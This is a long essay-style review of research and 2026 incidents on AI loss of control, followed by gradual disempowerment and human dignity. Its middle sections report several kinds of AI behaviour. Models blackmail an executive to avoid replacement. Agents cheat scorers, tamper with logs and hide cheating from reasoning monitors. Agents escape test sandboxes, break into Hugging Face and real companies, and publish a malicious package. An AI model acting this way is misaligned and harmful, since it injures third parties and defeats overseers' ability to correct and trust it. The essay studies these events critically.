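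The definition also requires goals that are not already certain to be met. The pharmacist's council approves plans that would presumably go ahead without its approval, so it arguably has no control even when every plan succeeds.

This definition is broad enough to cover much of ordinary life, and Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been losing control in this sense through AI far below superintelligence. They deal with this partly by distinguishing levels of control. For example, a family whose usual bakery closes has lost control over its choice of bread but not over whether it eats. A government would still need a stricter definition to decide what counts as an emergency.

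Safety engineers have long known that a system can fail even when none of its parts is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of the methods of safety engineering to AI. STAMP is a model of accidents that treats an organisation or machine as a set of controls that must each keep some process within safe limits. Analysts using STPA, a related technique, list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each process, and look for unsafe commands and the ways they could arise.

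Barrett and colleagues present a case study of a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They look for possible causes of failure in the controller, the means of carrying out its decisions, the process it controls and the sensors that report back. One can imagine the agents flagging messages exactly as they were trained to, while the people they watch adopt new slang. Analysts who trusted the short list of alerts would no longer know what was going on, even though no AI had deceived them.

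This case involves no hostile system, and better alignment would not obviously help. The method so far covers only simple arrangements. It doesn't fully deal with groups of agents or systems that modify themselves, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it could be applied to AGI or superintelligence.

### Tests of resistance and cheating

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems resist people when given a reason to. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, describes Anthropic's experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model managed the email of a fictional company. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

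Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it. The models almost never used blackmail when the scenario contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

This is resistance and a limited form of power-seeking, because the models used leverage over a person to avoid replacement. It isn't clear why they did so. They may have worked out that they couldn't pursue their goals once replaced, or they may have continued the story the way such stories usually go. The rates also describe models from 2025, which their makers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

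Training against misbehaviour can make it harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed the cheating in its written reasoning. When they penalised it heavily for such reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

This is cheating rather than resistance, because the penalties had trained the model to keep quiet about misbehaviour. But it means a model's silence is weak evidence of good behaviour.

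Cheating might also spread among agents that work together. An agent that saw a teammate get away with a shortcut could copy it, even if it did not want power or resent supervision. A company that tested each agent alone might conclude that they were all honest.

### Does the test create the behaviour?

Critics object that tests like the blackmail experiment prompt the behaviour that researchers find. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They write that researchers in both fields have relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and described behaviour in human terms that the evidence didn't justify.

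The blackmail scenario is contrived. The model happens to learn a secret about the person who wants to replace it, and it has only hours to act and few other apparent ways to succeed. The plot is familiar from thrillers, many of which are in the models' training data, so the models can probably predict that blackmail comes next.

Lynch and colleagues offer a partial answer by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If models were just playing along, one might expect the opposite. However, this comparison relies on what the model said it believed, which may not be what guided its actions.

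A staged test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. In 2026, though, agents from two companies attacked real organisations during tests that weren't designed to encourage them to escape.

### Agents that left their tests

The first signs appeared in May 2026, when OpenAI was training agents on tasks that some of them could not complete. One agent needed online documents but had no internet access, and it kept trying. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI writes that it had not meant to set an impossible task. A few days later, another agent left a note in a shared store of software, asking other agents to upload a file it needed. More agents found notes there and added their own, until the store became an improvised message board.

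In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained control of the software store. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised store offline on July 5 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Within two days, agents had created a new message board and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and made this public the next day.

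Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

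Task difficulty seems to have mattered a great deal. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Training had also rewarded such behaviour by accident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It got access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

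Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. That description fits the evidence better than an attempt to gain freedom does. The agents collected passwords and administrator rights because these helped them cheat for a better test score. This is power-seeking on a small scale, much as Omohundro had expected of a robot whose only goal was to play chess, but nothing OpenAI reports suggests that the agents planned to keep the power they gained.

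In another incident, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly visited a German programmers' website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They were only allowed to read the site, but they got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips for their task.

### What Claude believed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company had asked its Claude models to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and had told them that everything was a simulation without internet access. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests.

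Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it later concluded that the target was real.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Publishing the package required an email address. The model at first treated a phone number as necessary to get one, so it looked for money to pay for the number. Nobody had given it the goal of acquiring money. The goal arose as a step toward its task, which matches the argument about how power-seeking develops.

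Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it largely withdrew this judgement, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and found no others as severe in a search of about 481 million records.

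Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and strengthened the signs that the systems around it were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system.

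Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what they had done.

The company then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated beforehand that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is unclear how worrying the 30% rate is. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is harmless if it can reliably tell which ones are, and the original incidents suggest that Claude could not.

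### Accident, misalignment or loss of control?

All these incidents were accidents in the broad sense, because neither company intended the harm. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an incident was also misalignment if the system knowingly caused harm that its developer didn't want.

| Incident | What the system seems to have known | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | That they were cheating and had left their test environment | Misalignment |
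| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | That the systems might be real, though it explained the evidence away | Probably misalignment |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | That the company was real, but not that the attack was unauthorised | Partly misalignment, partly a mistake |
| The research model attacks an application | At first, little; it stopped once it concluded that the target was real | Mostly a mistake, with some biased reasoning |

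When Anthropic reran parts of the test, the research model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

Both companies lost control under the EU Code's definition, because they could not reliably direct their models, but not under the international report's definition, because they could still stop the tests and did. Aguirre's claim that companies have already lost control of their products is therefore true only under the EU Code's definition. The companies have published no estimates of the damage, but it was probably far below $1.4 billion, which would make each incident a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale.

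That label may be too comforting. OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for more than a week before the company connected them to the attack, and they were only trying to get test answers. More capable agents that behave the same way could do far more harm in a week. However, the agents were running without the safeguards in the companies' public products. OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch such behaviour, although another kind of monitor would have missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning misled that monitor as well.

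People also made decisions that contributed to the harm. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and the company resumed its hacking tests two days after taking the compromised store offline. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety. They say such a race could end with a superintelligence in charge of both countries, in addition to the familiar dangers of war and of being overtaken by a rival. OpenAI doesn't say that competition affected its decisions in July, so the incident is at most consistent with this argument.

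### The European Commission's response

In September, when the Commission was investigating the German website, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing that this was not the first time people had lost control over AI agents. He was evidently using the term as the EU's own Code does, since the claim would have been extraordinary under the stricter definition.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the attacks, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests to AI developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the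 models. Among other things, the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

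The AI Act may not apply in these cases because it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test, and some lawyers think it does not. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act would apply to a model that escapes while working for a customer but not to one that escapes from its developer's laboratory, where it may be running without the usual safeguards.

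## 2025–2026: loss of human value and dignity without revolt or abuse

The European Commission's questions about containment would not help the pharmacist whom nobody needs, because no AI system in her country has escaped and nobody has used one against her. Yet *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country could become like hers by small steps, and that the process could end as badly as a takeover.

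### Why institutions have served people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures today give people at least some of what they want, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without people, so even a selfish employer or ruler has to keep most people alive, trained and fairly cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

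In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. If AI does her work more cheaply, she loses her income, and businesses have less reason to provide what she wants.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such decisions too, and firms that keep people in charge to lose to firms that don't. Even the expectation that AI will replace people can speed up their replacement. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays may decide against ten years of training in radiology, and hospitals will then have fewer radiologists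 and a greater need for AI.

States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments built schools partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. States that live on oil revenue can more easily neglect their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same, and it could also use police drones that carry out every order.

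The comparison with oil states is probably the best evidence for this part of the argument, but it has exceptions. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions can evidently survive when the people who built them lose some of their leverage, though the Norwegian state still needs its citizens for nearly everything except the oil.

Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that ruined all its believers would disappear with them. This has limited how harmful an ideology can become, but the limit would no longer apply if AI systems wrote, chose and passed on most ideas. A small early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models trained on the posts, and a few lines of text could then bring out much the same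 personality in other companies' models.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI to give everyone an income, shifts the burden onto the state. A government that taxes its citizens' wages needs those citizens to prosper. If it taxes AI and pays its citizens instead, they rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on them.

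A tax on the owners of AI could replace workers' lost income without restoring their bargaining power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then raises output to 1,000 and replaces all the workers, so the owners receive everything. A tax of only 10% would give the former workers 100 units, more than the 60 they used to earn. But they could once protect their income by threatening to stop working, and they would have no such threat if a later government abolished the tax.

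Other remedies have a similar weakness. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content needs power over what they read, and it could also use that power against its critics. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. So people could lose influence in all three areas at once, even though each is supposed to keep the others in check.

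Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The pharmacist's disempowerment is relative. Her neighbours might not call it a catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss of human potential if it happened to everyone.

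They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. Their suggestions include tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that people create. These figures could give early warning, but a high share of AI decisions would not by itself show that the decisions were bad for people.

### Would the owners lose power too?

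The most serious objection is that this process would take power from most people but not from everyone. It appears in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If AI takes all the jobs, its earnings still go to its human owners, who can have AI invest the money for them. They would also remain the paying audience for culture, which would give them a large say in what AI produces.

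The same reasoning applies to politics. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems are aligned, these people will have truthful advisers to warn them before they lose control, and the group is small enough to make a deal. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power despite solved alignment at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

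One reply is that people can keep formal power but lose real control. British officials collect taxes in the name of the King, who has no real say in the rates or the spending. A president might end up in the same position if he signs laws that AI has drafted for reasons he can't follow. A ministry's AI might also serve the ministry's interests rather than those of any particular minister.

But British history also gives the objection some support. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings accepted their reduced role. Powerful people usually notice when they are losing power, and they often fight to keep it.

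The objection seems largely right about the people at the top. But it makes little difference to the pharmacist, who has no say in how her country is run, whether a few owners rule it or nobody does. Market competition could leave the owners with as much power as the president gained in his coup, even if none of them plotted against her or broke a law.

The notes also describe a world in which even the owners could lose. About 20 companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and pursue some aims of their own. People come to believe this is fine because it suits them, and the few who object fall behind. For this to happen, AI would have to stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of very capable AI systems are supposedly working on alignment, and that combination may not last.

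According to the notes, much of the problem could be left until people understand it better, because the decline would be gradual. But by then people may no longer be able to fix it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal argument that cooperation between people and AI becomes unstable once people lose leverage, meaning control over something the AI depends on.

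This argument also applies to legal protection. If the law protects people by making conflict damaging to AI, it works only while that damage is large compared with what the AI can produce. If the law still binds the AI after people have lost all leverage, then either another AI that cares about people must be enforcing it, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. However, the model treats AI as a party with its own interests, so it is less relevant to AI whose only interests are those of its owners.

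Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let things get so far. Scenarios of gradual disempowerment mostly include feedback that makes the trend worse and leave out the protests and political movements that might reverse it. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI to replace them might likewise strike or riot long before it could. The Statement on Superintelligence is already a mild form of resistance.

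This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, though people might still lose. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sharp, possibly violent break in society. Timing also matters, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

### Many small harms before a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" existential risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up. In Jedlička's summary of her main scenario, harms such as manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights together weaken society until it collapses.

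Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity for a week. People who trust official announcements and have some savings would probably get through it. After years of forged announcements and mass unemployment, the same attack could lead to looting and a breakdown of order. An investigator who looked only at the attack would then miss most of the cause.

"Accumulative" therefore describes how a catastrophe develops but doesn't specify who causes it. Several of Kasirzadeh's harms are plainly abuse, but the pharmacist's country could end up as it does without anyone abusing AI. Her country might also never collapse, and could stay peaceful, rich and resilient for centuries while its people decided nothing.

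Chin puts both ideas under "gradual loss of control", which makes this difference harder to see. In Chin's pathway based on the disempowerment scenario, AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive. Most of the protection would then have to come late, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The pharmacist's council would still have nothing to decide, even if these measures kept her fed.

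### A guardian for the whole human race

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AGI that always acts in humanity's best interests. Because it knows better, people consult it about careers and partners, and later about what to have for dinner. With less practice, they get worse at making decisions, thinking critically and even caring for one another. Eventually everyone lives as if under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for an adult who can't manage their own affairs.

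The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and nothing could compensate them for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over decisions until it is illogical to make their own.
4. Institutions will then resist decisions made by humans.

Krook defends the first with a comparison to American slavery, which slave owners justified by claiming that slaves were happy. He answers that nobody in captivity can be truly happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's remark shows that the owners misunderstood the singing, but not that someone whose life goes well under an AI's guidance must secretly be miserable.

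Krook's better argument rests on the idea that free people are not subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind owner is still unfree, because the owner could stop being kind at any time. By this test, a woman who asks an AI every evening what to cook is free only as long as she can ignore the answer, however good the meals are.

The third assumption is too sweeping. Sometimes it matters who makes a decision, as Weizenbaum thought it did in sentencing by a judge. An AI might choose a better husband for the pharmacist than she would, and she could still sensibly prefer to choose for herself. She would have less reason to insist on calculating a patient's dose by hand.

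The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth assumption. Insurers might refuse to cover doctors who overrule AI, or courts might treat ignoring its advice as negligence. People would then lose choices they had never agreed to give up.

### Can anyone lose their dignity?

Pope Leo XIV wrote about AI in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Church teaching about "safeguarding the human person". According to the Vatican press bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers' right to a living wage. The date links AI to the Church's long-standing concern with how employers treat people who depend on their work.

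*Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office, distinguishes four kinds of dignity. Everyone has "ontological" dignity simply by existing, and nothing can remove it. People can damage their moral dignity by acting badly, poverty can deprive them of social dignity, and illness or despair can make their lives feel undignified. A pope can therefore warn about threats to dignity and still hold that human worth is permanent.

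Thomas Hobbes wrote that a man's worth is his price, and that his dignity is the value the state puts on him. On that view, AI that did everything better and more cheaply could leave most people with very little worth or dignity. Immanuel Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has a dignity for which there is no equivalent. On his view, a pharmacist keeps her dignity even if a hospital replaces her labour with AI.

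On Kant's view, people's worth is inherent, so no machine can take it. This is the main objection to talk of lost dignity. It is correct about worth, but it doesn't cover people's standing and treatment, which include recognition and the conditions for a dignified life.

| What is at stake | Can people lose it because of AI? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | No, if worth is inherent | A woman whom software wrongly rejects for welfare is worth as much as before |
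| Recognition of that worth | Yes | No official will listen to her appeal |
| The conditions for a dignified life | Yes | She can't pay her rent, or has to give up all privacy to get help |

Enslaved people had the same inherent worth as their owners. Slavery still harmed them, and their equal worth is a large part of why it was wrong. A lack of recognition and poor living conditions also need different remedies. A guaranteed income could pay the rejected woman's rent without getting her a hearing.

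The pharmacist has an income and polite colleagues, so at most she has lost one kind of recognition. People still respect her as a person but no longer value her for what she contributes. Nobody has a right to be admired for a skill that a machine has surpassed, and people who lose one role can usually find another. It would be different if no role were left in which anyone needed them.

Even then, people might not have to feel degraded. Babies, many very old people and some severely disabled people contribute little or nothing to the economy, and most of us would say they have no less dignity than anyone else. The way a society treats them may be a fairly good guide to how it would treat everyone else once AI did the work, and many countries don't treat them very well.

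### The idea of the "superhuman"

Recognition of human value could begin to decline well before anyone builds superintelligence. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that merely calling AI "superhuman" encourages people to think less of human agency. In her view, this happens whether the speaker wants to sell AI or warn people about it. At a conference in 2023, she asked Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become more than human just by solving problems faster.

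People can accept the usual definition of superintelligence without making this mistake, because a system can outperform people at cognitive tasks without being a better friend or parent. Forklifts can lift far more than people can, and people don't feel diminished by them. But many people are prouder of their intelligence than of their strength, so they more easily conclude that an AI that is better at tasks is also better than us.

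Vallor also says that today's AI is "dark inside", meaning it has no experiences. Some researchers consider this an open question, but her argument about human value doesn't really depend on it, since a conscious machine wouldn't make anyone else worth less. Improvements in AI don't refute her either, because she denies that problem-solving was ever the measure of a person. It is less clear how much harm the word does. Bengio needs some term for systems that could outmanoeuvre people, and a milder one might make a real danger sound smaller.

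The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, briefly raises a related worry in a chapter about whether AI should become a legal person. He writes that if intelligence is no longer unique to humans, moral and legal systems that rest on this uniqueness will need to be reinterpreted. He calls this "the erosion of human exceptionalism".

The law may depend less on human intelligence than this suggests. Chesterman explains that it recognises people as persons because they are human. American courts refused to treat two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as persons, reasoning that rights go with duties. Critics replied that infants and people in comas have no such duties either, but are still persons. A legal system that protects newborns does not reserve protection for the most intelligent beings, so superintelligence would not by itself undermine that protection.

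A law that guarantees human standing would be of little use against a superintelligence that could ignore it. Chesterman lists such a law as one option, which would reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions. He also suggests that the question may one day be whether AI will recognise us. He thinks states could make AI a legal person but shouldn't at present, partly because companies could blame their mistakes on a "person" that owns nothing.

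### Could it be good not to be needed?

Some people would welcome a peaceful loss of human power, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, asks whether such a loss could be good from an impartial point of view. He notes that the industrial revolution reduced the influence of the aristocracy and that few people now regard that as bad.

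But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose lives improved when they got more of a say. If AI systems have no experiences, they can't benefit from power in this way. If they do have experiences, an impartial observer would have to count their interests, and Barnett's view becomes harder to dismiss. Even so, the aristocrats could still vote and find other work, while people in an AI-run country might be able to do neither.

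A more modest view is that people would be better off without *necessary* work. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a hundred years a 15-hour week might be enough, and that the difficulty would be learning to use the free time well. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* extends the idea to decisions, arguing that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a serious mistake. Patients at the pharmacist's hospital would probably agree if her mistakes had made some of them ill.

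Research on retirement gives this view some support. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to show that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. This suggests that unemployment hurts partly because people feel they are failing to do what others expect of them. If nobody expected anyone to work, having no job might hurt much less.

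The comparison with retirement is imperfect because most retired people once had jobs and feel that they have earned their pensions. People born after the end of work would have no memory of working or of earning their income. Retired people also keep their political influence, which is considerable in some countries. Leisure compensates people much better for losing a job than for losing political influence.

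### Evidence on judgement, skills and jobs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of dependence on AI, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, using software that protected users' privacy. It looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

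In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into giving the economy more weight than they really think it deserves. Or it could write their letter to the council in a way that misrepresents their opinion.

The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships or health. Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages, down to the emojis, and tell them to wait three or four hours before replying. A few later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

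Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse without intending to. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and it may just be that different people were leaving ratings.

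The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. It also isn't fully independent of the theory, because two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two worked at Anthropic, whose product they were studying.

Its findings are relevant to value loss in the sense of eroded values, but barely relevant to lost worth or standing. The pharmacist understands her situation, knows what she cares about and acts accordingly. Sharma and colleagues would not count her as disempowered, because they deliberately exclude cases where the world fails to match a person's values.

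They don't treat every lost skill as disempowering either. A sailor with satellite navigation doesn't need to know how to navigate by the stars. Some lost skills matter more, and two studies suggest that AI can cause such losses. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse than them in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

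*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but this was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

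These studies are relevant to economic worth, since employers pay for skills, and to people's ability to take back control. Doctors who can no longer work without AI will find it harder to notice its mistakes or refuse to use it, though a patient loses nothing if the AI is always available and always better than the doctor. Neither study tests Krook's much broader prediction that people will forget how to think critically and care for one another.

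*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap arose because employers hired fewer people, not because of layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

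The 1.5 million figure is the gap from a trend line, so it depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Companies hired unusually many office workers during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later made expansion more expensive. AI probably explains some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the total.

In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. High wages today would therefore be weak evidence against their theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

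The figures relate most directly to economic worth. A graduate who never gets a first office job loses the income and the chance to learn the work, although nobody has dismissed her. Employment figures can't measure how much her family and friends respect her or how much say she has in how her country is run.
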